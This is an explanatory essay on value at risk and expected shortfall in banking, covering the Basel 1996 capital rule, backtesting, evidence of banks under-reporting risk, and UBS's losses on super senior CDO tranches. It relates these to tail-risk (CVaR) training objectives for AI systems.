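# What the history of value at risk in banking teaches about tail-risk objectives for AI

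## Value at risk, expected shortfall and tail-risk objectives for AI

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability, such as 1%, over a stated period, such as one day. Linsmeier and Pearson (1996), in *Risk Measurement*, trace its use by large financial firms to the late 1980s. It spread quickly after October 1994, when the American bank J.P. Morgan released its own method, RiskMetrics. Bank regulators soon began to base capital requirements on VaR. The main alternative, expected shortfall (ES), is the average loss in the worst cases. Machine-learning researchers usually call it conditional value at risk (CVaR).

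AI researchers have adopted both value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall. A system that does well on average may still do great damage in a small share of cases, and one natural remedy is to train it on its worst outcomes as well as its average. Banks have about thirty years of experience with people working to meet such measures. VaR did not capture most of the danger before the losses of 2007 and 2008, and traders found ways around it. Some of these failures came from the mathematics and would probably recur wherever VaR is used, but others came from bonuses, rival banks and falling markets, which may have no equivalent in a neural network.

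### Defining the two measures

Write *L* for the loss on a portfolio over the holding period, with gains counted as negative losses, and *a* for the tail level, the worst fraction of cases under study. Then VaR is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability no greater than *a*:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_a(L) = \min\{x : P(L > x) \le a\}$$

A one-day VaR of £10 million at the worst-1% level means that the portfolio should lose more than £10 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or once every five months. Without its tail level and holding period the figure means nothing, as Linsmeier and Pearson stress. In the mid-1990s RiskMetrics used the worst 5% and the oil company Mobil the worst 0.3%, so nobody could have compared their figures directly. (Finance texts often quote the complement: a "99% VaR" is VaR at the worst-1% level.)

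VaR marks the point where the tail begins and carries no information about what lies beyond it. If VaR is $1,000, asks Daníelsson (2025), in *Risk Measures*, a set of lecture slides from the London School of Economics, is the potential loss $1,001 or $10 million? ES answers that question with an average. Wang (2021), in *Goodhart's Law and Risk Optimization*, writes it as the mean of VaR over every tail level from zero up to the chosen one:

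$$\mathrm{ES}_a(L) = \frac{1}{a}\int_0^a \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du$$

The choice between VaR and ES matters when the tail of the loss distribution has an unusual shape, but it hardly matters when losses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). In that case, VaR at the worst-5% level is always 1.645 standard deviations and ES is always 2.063, so either can be calculated from the other.

### Three ways to estimate a tail

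Nobody can observe risk directly. At the end of a trading day a bank knows what it lost, but not what it might have lost, so it has to estimate the distribution of possible losses. The textbook *Value-at-Risk* credits J.P. Morgan's 1995 RiskMetrics documentation with sorting the estimation methods into the three categories most writers still use.

Linsmeier and Pearson apply two of these methods to a single contract. On 20 May 1996, an American company has a contract to pay $15 million and receive £10 million in 91 days. The contract's value depends on the exchange rate and two interest rates. The normal formula assumes that changes in these three rates follow a bell curve, so VaR can be calculated from the standard deviation of the contract's daily change in value. That standard deviation is about $52,500, and multiplying it by 1.65 gives a one-day VaR of $86,625 at the worst-5% level.

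Historical simulation makes no assumption about the curve. It takes the changes in the three rates on each of the last 100 business days, applies each day's changes to the current contract, and ranks the resulting gains and losses. The VaR is the fifth-worst result, a loss of $97,230. This is 12% higher than the first answer, for the same contract, day and tail level.

The third method, Monte Carlo simulation, replaces the historical changes with simulated ones. As GlobalCapital's *Value-at-Risk Methodologies* explains, the analyst picks a distribution for each rate. A computer then draws many random scenarios, revalues the portfolio in each, and ranks the results to find the VaR.

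Each method is weakest in the far tail. VoxEU's *Here be dragons* (2017) applies the normal formula to a $1,000 holding in the S&P 500 share index and estimates that a daily loss of $45 would occur once in a thousand years. The actual loss on 19 October 1987 was $229. Historical simulation cannot produce a loss worse than the worst day in its window, which was $143,207 for the currency contract. With 100 days of data, the worst 1% is a single observation. Monte Carlo can generate any number of bad days, but only of the kinds that the chosen distribution contains.

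VaR estimates are even more uncertain over longer holding periods. The usual shortcut is to multiply a one-day VaR by the square root of the number of days, which is correct only if daily returns are normal, independent and equally variable. In *The Emperor has no Clothes*, Daníelsson (2001) judged that if the one-day VaR was 1 million, a ten-day VaR of 1.5 million was as plausible as 6 million.

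### Two loans

Suppose a bank makes two loans that default independently. Each has a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing, and the bank measures VaR at the 95% level. Each loan defaults less than 5% of the time, so its VaR is 0. The chance that at least one of them defaults is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or 7.84%. That is more than 5%, so the VaR of the two loans together is 100, even though the VaR of each loan alone is 0.

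ES behaves better. The worst 5% of cases for one loan consists of the 4% in which it defaults and another 1% in which nothing happens, so the average is 4/5 of 100, or 80. For the pair, both loans default in 0.16% of cases, at a loss of 200, and the other 4.84% of the tail brings a loss of 100. The average is 103.2, well under the 160 that the two separate figures add up to. (Many textbooks define ES as the average loss given that the loss has reached VaR. That is fine for smooth distributions, but for one loan it would give 4, because every outcome reaches a VaR of 0.)

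A lender with 200 to place could also put it all into one loan with the same 4% default rate:

| Position | Average loss | VaR, worst 5% | ES, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loan of 100 | 4 | 0 | 80 |
| Two independent loans of 100 | 8 | 100 | 103.2 |
| One loan of 200 | 8 | 0 | 160 |

The single large loan is the safer way to lend 200 if judged by VaR, but much the riskier if judged by ES. Daníelsson's 2001 paper gives a larger example, from the mathematician Marco Avellaneda, with 100 bonds that each pay 2 with probability 99% and lose 100 with probability 1%. At the worst-5% level, buying 100 units of one bond has a VaR of -200, which means a gain of 200, while buying one unit of each of the 100 bonds has a VaR of 106, which means a loss.

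The property that VaR violates in these examples is subadditivity. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, made it one of four conditions that a sensible measure should satisfy, and they called a measure that meets all four "coherent". With *R* for the measured risk, the conditions are:

- Monotonicity: if one position loses at least as much as another in every outcome, its *R* is at least as high.
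- Translation invariance: adding a certain sum of cash to a position lowers *R* by that sum.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling a position doubles *R*.
- Subadditivity: *R*(*L*₁ + *L*₂) ≤ *R*(*L*₁) + *R*(*L*₂).

ES meets all four conditions. VaR always meets the first three but can fail the last. One reason to require the last condition is that a merger should not by itself create risk. The condition is also useful in practice, because when it holds, a bank can limit the risk each trading desk takes and know that its total risk is no more than the sum of those limits.

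Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity Re–Examined*, proved that VaR is subadditive far enough into the tail for a broad class of assets, including those whose returns have much fatter tails than the bell curve. They saw no reason to give up VaR on this ground alone. The axioms also have weaknesses. A bank that doubles an already huge position may more than double its risk, because selling it would push the price down.

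The defence of VaR looks right for ordinary shares and major currencies. But the exceptions Daníelsson and colleagues list are assets that hardly move until they collapse, such as a pegged currency or a risky bond. Loans follow the same pattern, and so does an AI system that behaves well nearly every time but causes serious harm in a handful of cases. The loan example is therefore a better guide to AI than the share index.

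### A formula that a computer can minimize

Working out ES seems to require finding VaR first, since one has to know where the tail starts before averaging over it. Inside an optimization this is a nuisance, because the starting point moves whenever the portfolio changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, found a way round it:

$$\mathrm{ES}_a(L) = \min_c \left\{ c + \frac{1}{a}\, E\big(\max(L - c,\, 0)\big) \right\}$$

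Here *E* is the average over all outcomes and *c* is a trial threshold. The second term is the average amount by which losses exceed the threshold, multiplied by 1/*a*. Raising *c* increases the first term but can reduce the second. For the single loan, *c* = 0 gives 0 + 20 × 4 = 80, *c* = 50 gives 50 + 20 × 2 = 90, and *c* = 100 gives 100. The minimum is 80, which is the ES, and it occurs at *c* = 0, which is the VaR.

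Because the right-hand side is a minimization, a computer can search over the threshold and the portfolio at the same time. With a finite list of scenarios, the average becomes a sum, and the problem often reduces to linear programming, a standard technique that can handle very large portfolios. ES is never lower than VaR at the same tail level, so a portfolio with low ES also has low VaR, but low VaR doesn't guarantee low ES, as the loan of 200 shows.

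Rockafellar and Uryasev noted that the method would also work outside finance. It suits machine learning because training already works by drawing a batch of examples, computing an average over them and adjusting the system slightly to improve that average. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) built on both the 1999 axioms and the 2000 formula to train decision-making systems. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) and *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both still cite the 2000 paper.

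### Tail-risk objectives for AI

Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. At each step the system receives a description of its situation, called the state, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward or cost. The policy is the rule that picks the actions. For a robot, it turns sensor readings into motor commands, and for a language model, it turns a prompt into an answer. Training runs the policy many times, adds up the rewards from each run (usually giving later ones less weight) and adjusts the policy so that behaviour with a high total becomes more likely. Many methods also train a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward or cost is still to come from a given state and action.

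The usual aim is the highest average total. *ACReL* (2021) sets beside it the tail version, in which the aim is the highest average over the worst fraction of totals. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) states the problem in terms of costs, which brings out the likeness to a bank's portfolio:

$$\min_\pi \ \mathrm{ES}_a\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t C_t\right)$$

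Here *π* is the policy, *C*ₜ is the cost at step *t*, and *γ* is a discount factor no greater than 1. A developer can instead maximize average reward while keeping the ES of the cost below a set limit. Both versions are tail-risk objectives, which are training goals or constraints that depend on a system's worst outcomes and not only on its average outcome.

A bank's losses are already measured in money, but an AI developer often has to get costs from another model. For language models, this is typically a reward model or a cost model, trained on human judgments to score how good or how harmful an answer is. In robotics, a simulator produces the costs, and a critic may then predict them. All of these can produce a learned tail estimate, which is a prediction of the bad tail by a model fitted to data. Data in the tail are scarce, since a thousand simulated runs contain only ten from the worst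 1%.

A bank with a year of daily results has only two or three tail observations. A developer with a simulator has more and can always run it again, but extra runs don't reveal failures that the simulator leaves out. Daníelsson and a co-author (2023), writing about AI in financial regulation, note that rare and mostly unique events are hard to learn from, and more computing power does not obviously change that. The 2024 paper on catastrophic risk uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that fits a curve to the most extreme observations and extends it past them. This helps if the unseen part of the tail follows the same pattern as the seen part.

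Developers also need to choose the tail level carefully. Suppose a language model causes harm worth 100 in one answer out of 100,000 and no harm in the rest. At the worst-5% level, VaR is 0 and ES is 0.02, which is twenty times the average harm of 0.001. Whenever the share of answers that cause any harm is smaller than the tail level, ES is a constant multiple of the average, so a developer who trains against ES is in effect training against the average.

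### Describing, limiting, optimizing

People use tail numbers in three ways, and the same number can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. For example, the single loan's VaR of 0 is incomplete as a description, but it is harmless to a risk manager who also knows about the 4% default rate.

Suppose the bank forbids any desk to hold a position with a VaR above zero at the worst-5% level. A single loan with less than a 5% chance of default passes at any size, while a hundred such loans together can breach the limit. A lender who wants to grow therefore has a reason to make one loan of 10,000 instead of a hundred loans of 100, which makes the bank less safe. The 1996 Basel capital rule used VaR in roughly this way, but it imposed a capital charge that rose with VaR instead of a flat ban.

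A computer program that searches thousands of possible loans for the highest interest income under the same VaR limit will settle on loans with an estimated default rate just under 5%. It will also favour loans whose default rate has been underestimated, even if nobody intends it, because their risk looks low for the interest they pay. Replacing VaR with ES fixes the first problem but not the second. A loan of 400 with an estimated default rate of 1% has an ES of 80, the same as the original loan of 100, but if the true rate is 4%, its ES is 320.

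Wang makes a related point about comparisons between the two measures. Statisticians like to test VaR and ES on the same portfolio. Once a regulator has chosen one of them, banks manage their portfolios by it, so in practice the two never face the same portfolio. (Wang has also proved results about how each holds up under optimization.)

This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern seen in past data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the best-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Daníelsson's 2001 paper adds a corollary for banks: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes."

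His reasoning has less to do with cheating than with how banks respond to forecasts. Unlike a weather forecast, which does not change the weather, a risk forecast changes risk because banks act on it. If many banks act on similar forecasts at once, prices move in ways that were absent from the calmer data behind the models. Taken literally, the corollary is too strong, and he grants in the same paper that risk models work well enough for banks' internal purposes. But it has held up well as a warning about what happens between the second use and the third.

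### Four ways a tail number fails

Model risk is the risk of loss because a model is wrong or wrongly applied. In his 2001 survey, Daníelsson tested common models on daily data from the 1990s and counted exceptions, the days when the loss exceeded the VaR. At the worst-1% level, the normal model produced between 0.37 and 2.18 times the expected number of exceptions, depending on the asset and how much past data it used. These were single assets with plentiful data, so a whole bank's portfolio would be harder to model. According to summaries on his website, Models and Risk, such models are least reliable when markets are in turmoil.

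Gaming lowers the measured risk without lowering the actual risk. Suppose a trader whose portfolio has a VaR of 10 million buys options that cover losses beyond 8 million, and pays for them by selling twice as many options that cover losses beyond 12 million. VaR drops to 8 million, but a market fall that would have cost 30 million now costs 44 million. Daníelsson and Zhou concluded that a bank can easily underreport VaR without breaking any rule. In 2001 Daníelsson thought that ES would make the options trick impossible, but the 2025 slides say only that ES is harder to manipulate. A search program that drifts towards loans whose risk is underestimated is also gaming in the sense used here, even if no trader is dishonest.

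A third pattern is procyclicality. Daníelsson (2022) points out in *Perceived and actual risk* that while a price bubble grows, returns are high and steady and the models report falling risk, which encourages everyone to take on more. When the bubble bursts, the reported risk jumps, and banks that must stay under a risk limit have to sell into a falling market. *An Academic Response to Basel II*, a critique of the next round of bank-capital rules, warned that VaR could in this way cause crashes that would not otherwise happen. The effect requires many institutions in one market, so its relevance to AI is less obvious than that of model risk or gaming.

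The last is false assurance, where people relax because a number exists. J.P. Morgan's chairman wanted the whole bank's risk in a single figure for a 4:15 meeting each day, and he got one. Daníelsson (2008) complained in *Blame the Models* that having a number seemed to matter more than having a correct one, and a VoxEU column suggested that buyers of risk software may prefer a figure without a margin of error. The 2025 slides repeat a story from a friend who sold such software. A regulator inspecting a bank asked the risk manager whether he used a risk model, and when he said yes, the regulator ticked a box and left.

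## How the 1996 Basel rule made banks' own risk estimates set their capital

The daily risk figure for J.P. Morgan's chairman only described the bank's risk, and no regulator based anything on it. According to getAbstract's summary of a textbook by the finance professor Philippe Jorion, the bank reported a daily trading VaR of $15 million in 1994 at the 5% level, meaning it should have expected to lose more than that on 5% of trading days, or about once a month.

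When the bank released RiskMetrics that October, it gave away a fifty-page technical document and a data set of volatilities and correlations for about twenty markets. Banks then had few common standards for measuring risk, and the method soon became the benchmark, as MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001) recounts.

In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which the large economies agree on common banking rules, set capital requirements mainly with loans in mind. (Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.) In April 1995 the Committee proposed a further requirement for market risk, which its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) defines as the risk of losses from movements in market prices. It issued the final amendment in January 1996. Banks had until the end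 of 1997 to comply and could use either a standard formula or, under supervision, their own internal models (Basel Committee press release, December 1996). In the United States, the OCC (1996), which supervises national banks, issued a matching rule with two other agencies in September 1996.

The case for internal models was reasonable. A large bank's trading book may hold tens of thousands of positions that depend on several thousand prices and rates, and a supervisor could hardly model all of that better than the bank. Jorion also argued, in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* (2002), that rules which ignore market risk, like those of 1988, can push banks towards riskier positions. But the amendment also gave banks a financial incentive to produce low VaR estimates, since a lower VaR now meant a lower capital requirement.

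### The charge, step by step

A bank with an approved model first estimates its VaR at the worst-1% level over ten trading days, from at least a year of past data. It may take the shortcut of multiplying a one-day VaR by the square root of ten. It then averages this figure over the last 60 trading days and multiplies the average by a factor *k*, which is at least 3. The capital charge is the result, or the previous day's VaR if that is higher:

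$$\text{Charge}_t = \max\left(\mathrm{VaR}_{t-1},\ \frac{k}{60}\sum_{i=1}^{60}\mathrm{VaR}_{t-i}\right)$$

For example, a bank with a steady one-day VaR of $10 million has a ten-day VaR of $31.6 million and a capital charge of $94.9 million. Each $1 million cut from its daily VaR lowers the charge by about $9.5 million.

The capital charges were large enough to matter. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, calculated an average charge of $1.67 billion for a group of large banks in 2008. That was only 4.1% of the banks' core capital, but about half of what they paid in dividends that year. Trading portfolios also grew, from about 2.5% of American banks' assets in the early 1990s to about 10%, or $2 trillion, in 2017, according to *Banks Next Top Model* (2022).

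### What the backtest could detect

A bank that calculates its own capital requirement has an incentive to make it low, so the Committee added a check in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Every quarter, the bank compares its VaR with its actual trading results on each of the last 250 trading days and counts the exceptions, which are days when it lost more than its VaR. The comparison uses one-day VaR because a trading portfolio changes too much over ten days for a ten-day comparison to mean much.

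A correct model should produce two or three exceptions a year. A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, where *k* stays at 3. A bank with five to nine is in the yellow zone, where *k* rises in steps from 3.4 to 3.85 unless the bank can show that its model is sound. A bank with ten or more is in the red zone, where *k* rises to 4 and the supervisor may stop the bank from using the model.

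If every day carries the same independent probability *p* of an exception, the chance of exactly *n* exceptions in a year is

$$P(n) = \binom{250}{n}\, p^n (1-p)^{250-n}$$

For a correct model *p* is 0.01, and adding up the chances for *n* = 0 to 4 gives 89.2%. The same sum for worse models gives the rest of the table:

| True exception rate | Expected exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
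| 1% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate has a 44% chance of passing without penalty, and it almost never reaches the red zone. Stricter limits would not have solved this. If the yellow zone had started at three exceptions, 46% of correct models would have landed outside the green zone, and 12% of models with the doubled rate would still have passed.

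The Committee acknowledged this problem and introduced the yellow zone because no single cut-off could separate good models from bad ones. More data would help, but slowly. With 1,000 trading days of data, which take about four years to collect, a cut-off that wrongly rejects about 5% of correct models still passes about 15% of models that produce exceptions at twice the intended rate. Four years is a long time for a trading desk.

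The table also makes the test look more reliable than it is, because it assumes that exceptions are independent. In a *Panel Discussion* of the amendment, one contributor criticised the framework for treating a year as 250 independent experiments. Market turmoil tends to last for weeks, so a poor model can pass for years and then have many exceptions in one quarter.

Another problem is the trading results that banks compared with VaR. VaR covers possible losses on the positions a bank holds at the end of the day, but Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson found in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management* that most banks compared it with profits that also included fees and revenue from trading during the day. Suppose results follow a bell curve and this extra income lifts the average daily profit to half a standard deviation. A bank could then report a VaR one-fifth too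 low and still have exceptions on only 0.9% of days, below the 1% target. The Committee had warned in 1996 that fee income could mask problems. It urged banks to run a second backtest using the results they would have had if their positions had not changed, but let national supervisors decide how much weight to give each test.

A bank's zone depended only on its number of exceptions, and a loss just above VaR counted the same as a loss of five times VaR. Supervisors could, however, consider the size of a loss when they judged a bank in the yellow zone.

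### Banks that set VaR too high

Banks had an incentive to report a low VaR, but the early evidence suggested that they tended to report one that was too high. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) used the confidential daily results and VaR figures of six large American banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. Across 3,640 bank-days, correct models would have produced about 36 exceptions, but the banks had only 16. At four of the banks, the average VaR was from 1.6 to more than 3 times the actual loss at the threshold of the worst 1% of days.

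Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found an even more extreme pattern at the six largest Canadian banks, with two exceptions in 7,354 trading days against an expected 74. They estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%.

The way banks built their models helped to keep losses below VaR. Many calculated VaR separately for different parts of the business and added the results, with little or no allowance for gains in one part offsetting losses in another. The rules required this when a bank combined separate figures for the major types of risk. Fee income also helped to keep losses below VaR. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, added a cause that the original paper had not listed: supervisors punish a bank for too many exceptions but not for too few.

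High VaRs were not necessarily accurate, however. Of the 16 American exceptions, 14 fell between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. At one bank, the average loss on an exception day was more than four times the average VaR. Berkowitz and O'Brien built a simpler model that used no data on a bank's positions. It forecast risk only from the bank's past profits and losses, giving more weight to recent swings. At four of the five banks that had exceptions, this model's VaR was 80% to 250% higher during the turmoil than in the three months before, while the banks' own figures changed by between −20% and +30%. On average, the simpler model would have required less capital, and its misses were no worse in total.

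The banks' VaR was therefore too high in calm markets and too slow to rise in turbulent ones. The capital rule was partly responsible because it required at least a year of data, which limited how quickly a model could respond.

### Under-reporting when capital is scarce

Begley and colleagues studied 497 quarterly observations from 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. Their test relies on the fact that a bank taking more risk should report a higher VaR but still have one exception per hundred days. If exceptions become more common after a bank's capital falls, its VaR has become too low for its risk, whatever that risk is.

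They found that when a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. The estimate allows for lasting differences between banks and for events that hit all of them in the same quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, the increase corresponds to a VaR about 20% lower than an honest bank would report.

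A bank that was badly prepared for the financial crisis could also have lost capital and had a poor model at the same time, without deliberately understating its risk. To separate this explanation from deliberate understatement, Begley and colleagues used the border between the green and yellow zones. A bank with three exceptions in the last three quarters can still expect to finish the year in the green zone, so it has good reason to be careful. One with four or more can expect extra scrutiny anyway, so it has less to lose from another exception. Banks expecting to stay green averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, while those expecting to be yellow averaged 2.38. Among banks close to the border, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48.

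The difference is large, but only 24 observations fall in the yellow group. Exceptions also cluster, so a bank that has just had five is likely to have more even if it reports its risk honestly. Begley and colleagues reply that clustering should make exceptions rise gradually across the border rather than suddenly. That is right in principle, but 24 observations may not be enough to tell a jump from a steep slope.

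Other evidence makes deliberate under-reporting more plausible. Begley and colleagues found that reported VaR responded less to recent market volatility when a bank was short of capital, as one would expect if the bank chose convenient assumptions. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that banks with less capital reported lower risk on loans they had made jointly with other banks. Because the banks were rating the same loans, bad luck in the markets cannot easily explain the difference. The study covered loans rather than trading positions, but banks have the same motive to under-report risk on both.

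### How both findings can be true

The two sets of studies mostly cover different market conditions. The banks in Begley and colleagues' study should have had about 0.63 exceptions per quarter. They averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. The overall average of 0.54 is close to the expected rate only because it combines long periods in which VaR was far too high with a short one in which it was far too low. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, also found that VaR at a number of large banks was highly conservative before the crisis, and that exceptions were excessive and clustered during it. The Canadian study appeared in 2008, too early to cover most of the crisis.

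The incentives also changed. A bank with plenty of spare capital loses little by reporting a high VaR, because it already holds more than the rule demands, whereas exceptions lead to awkward questions. A bank near its minimum has a strong reason to lower its VaR, because that reduces the capital it must hold, and it can do so while still looking prudent. If it normally reports 150 when the true figure is 100, a 20% cut brings the report down to 120. Backtests in calm markets won't catch the cut, because 120 is still above the true figure, and the missing margin shows up only when volatility rises.

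So the banks did not consistently cheat, but the average accuracy of VaR is weak evidence of whether they cheated when they stood to gain from it. In AI, a learned tail estimate can likewise pass a test on ordinary data and still fail in the situations where an error would most benefit the system being tested.

### Warnings and replies

Critics had raised several of these problems before the evidence came in. In *Against Value-at-Risk*, the options trader Nassim Taleb (1997) wanted banks to stop using VaR in its existing form. He was replying to Jorion, who wanted to keep VaR and supplement it with other methods. Taleb argued mainly that nobody could estimate the probability of rare losses well enough, especially in portfolios of many securities. He reported that portfolios of 75 securities often moved by seven or more standard deviations in quiet markets. If returns followed a bell curve,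 a one-day fall that large would happen about once in three billion years.

He also expected VaR to become "the alibi bankers will give shareholders" after a disaster, and to encourage people without the right training to take risks they did not understand. He preferred a list of specific scenarios and the loss each would cause, without probabilities.

Jorion (1996) had already pointed out in *Risk2* that VaR figures contain sampling error, but he still considered them indispensable. In Taleb's account of their dispute, the two agreed on many of the core points and differed mainly about what to do.

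The losses of autumn 1998 support Taleb's view of the tail. His prediction about behaviour is harder to test, and the early studies don't fit the simple account that VaR led banks to hold too little capital. His alternative, a list of scenarios without probabilities, also has weaknesses. A supervisor can't count exceptions against it, and a bank that can choose its scenarios can leave out those that would embarrass it.

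In *An Academic Response to Basel II*, published in May 2001, Daníelsson and six co-authors, including Charles Goodhart, criticized the Basel Committee for not considering how banks would react. They warned about crashes, drawing on simulations in which VaR limits kept more risk-tolerant institutions from buying when prices fell, so buyers disappeared just as other banks had to sell.

Jorion answered this kind of criticism in 2002, using the 1998 crisis as a test case. Daily trading results at the six American banks had an average correlation of only 0.12, which suggested that the banks did not hold the same positions. Their capital was also well above the required minimum, so the new charge could hardly have forced them to sell. The charge also moves slowly because it uses a 60-day average. If a bank's VaR doubled overnight and *k* was 3, its charge would rise by only 1.7% the next day and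 take 60 trading days to double.

The last point is the most convincing, because it follows from the formula. The first is weaker than it looks, since Berkowitz and O'Brien found that the correlations roughly doubled when they compared five-day results. Jorion's reply also applies only to the regulatory charge, and a bank's own VaR limits can force its traders to sell much faster. If the requirement was not binding in 1998, the early studies could not have shown how banks behave when it is binding.

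### When misreporting paid

The arithmetic of the penalty was surprisingly kind to a bank that under-reported. Suppose the true VaR is 100 and *k* is 3, so an honest bank needs 300 of capital. Another bank with the same positions reports 80:

| Exceptions in the year | *k* | Capital required on a reported VaR of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.00 | 240 |
| 5 | 3.40 | 272 |
| 6 | 3.50 | 280 |
| 7 | 3.65 | 292 |
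| 8 | 3.75 | 300 |
| 9 | 3.85 | 308 |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | 320 |

Even after the penalty, the second bank needs less than 300 in capital unless it has at least eight exceptions. If results follow a bell curve, a VaR that is 20% too low produces exceptions on 3.1% of days. The second bank's requirement then averages about 294, compared with 305 for the honest bank, which sometimes lands in the yellow zone through bad luck. With fatter tails, the second bank's average requirement is even lower. It is 266 under one common fat-tailed distribution (Student's *t* with four degrees of freedom), which produces exceptions on only 2% of days.

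These figures leave out the supervisor's judgment, which could be the larger threat. If the bank reaches the red zone, the supervisor might stop it from using its own model. The chance of that zone being reached within a year is about 26% in the bell-curve case and 3% in the fat-tailed case.

A steeper penalty or a stronger test could have made under-reporting unprofitable. Under the rule as it stood, the bank chose the data, method and assumptions behind its own capital requirement, and a supervisor could not easily tell whether an assumption was honest or merely convenient. JPMorgan's change of a risk model in 2012 is the best-known later case. A bank that under-reported saved capital at once and paid any penalty later, perhaps after markets had recovered and new capital was cheaper. A bank in trouble could therefore gain from under-reporting even if the expected penalty was larger than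 the saving.

The delay was valuable to banks that were short of capital. Begley and colleagues found a stronger effect at banks with large trading books and at banks whose share price had recently fallen. The effect was strongest in the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, when a one-standard-deviation drop in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

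## UBS and the 2007–2008 losses that value at risk missed

A bank can report a VaR that is far too low without being short of capital or meaning to mislead anyone. Before the crisis, UBS had a AA+ credit rating and a reputation for caution, and no daily trading loss had exceeded its VaR since 1998. In 2007 and the first half of 2008 it wrote down its assets by about $42.8 billion, mainly because of American mortgages. About $21.7 billion of this came from one type of security that its VaR model treated as almost riskless. These figures come from *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's account of what went wrong.

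### What a super senior tranche is

A mortgage-backed bond begins with a pool of home loans. The arranging bank divides the pool's income into ranked slices called tranches. When borrowers default, the lowest tranche bears the losses until it is worth nothing, then the next one up does, and so on. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) does the same with bonds in place of loans. The arranger buys tranches from many mortgage pools, combines them and divides the result into new tranches. Rating agencies gave the top tranche, called super senior, their best grade, AAA, and it ranked ahead of other AAA tranches in the same CDO.

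UBS's CDO desk in New York concentrated on "mezzanine" CDOs, which consist of lower-ranking tranches. The Economist's *Wealth Mismanagement* (2008) notes that these earned higher fees but lost more value when the markets seized up.

A made-up example shows why super senior tranches could collapse so quickly. Suppose that every bond in a CDO absorbs the losses on its mortgage pool between 5% and 8%, and that the super senior tranche starts to lose money once the bonds have lost 40% of their value. If each pool loses 5%, the bonds lose nothing. At 6.2%, the bonds have lost 40% and the super senior tranche is still intact. At 8%, the bonds and the tranche are all worthless. An extra 1.8 percentage points of mortgage losses is therefore enough to wipe out a tranche that was protected against the first 40% of losses on the bonds.

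The example assumes that all the pools do equally badly. If they failed independently, good pools would make up for bad ones and the tranche would be very safe. Daníelsson argued in 2008 that the rating agencies had assumed something close to independence, although mortgage defaults tend to happen together in a downturn. UBS's auditors had told a senior risk committee that these tranches could erode suddenly, but the regulator found no sign that anyone followed up on the warning before the crisis.

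### Why UBS kept $50 billion of them

Super senior tranches paid so little that few outside investors wanted them. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the CDO business worked towards the end of the boom only because arrangers such as UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup kept these tranches themselves. UBS held about $50 billion of them just before the crisis. Salmon pointed out in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds* that UBS had bought $20.8 billion of that total from other firms, so its own unsold tranches explain only part of the holding.

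The tranches were attractive because UBS lent money to all its trading businesses on the same cheap terms, whatever they did with it. A desk could borrow at a rate that reflected the bank's AA+ rating, buy a tranche that paid slightly more, and book the difference as profit. If the difference were a tenth of a percentage point, $1 billion of tranches would earn $1 million a year and $50 billion would earn $50 million, so the trade was worth doing only on a huge scale. The desk never had more than about 40 people, but it was responsible for around $12 billion of write-downs in 2007 alone.

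### How the risk dropped out of VaR

UBS calculated VaR by historical simulation over the previous five years, according to its 2008 annual report (reprinted in its *Registration Document for the Issuance of Standard Warrants*, 2009). A CDO created in 2006 had no five-year price history, so the bank had to use the history of a broader type of product. UBS explained in its April 2008 shareholder report that a position's AAA rating determined which history the model used. Prices in those histories had barely moved until the third quarter of 2007, so even unhedged super senior tranches added little to VaR.

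The bank had no other data that could correct the rating. Its trading systems did not record borrowers' credit scores, the age of the mortgages, or whether a loan had first claim on the house, and they did not distinguish a CDO from an ordinary mortgage-backed bond. UBS's research analysts published a good deal about the worsening mortgage market and held a telephone presentation for investors called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but they too expected AAA securities to be safe.

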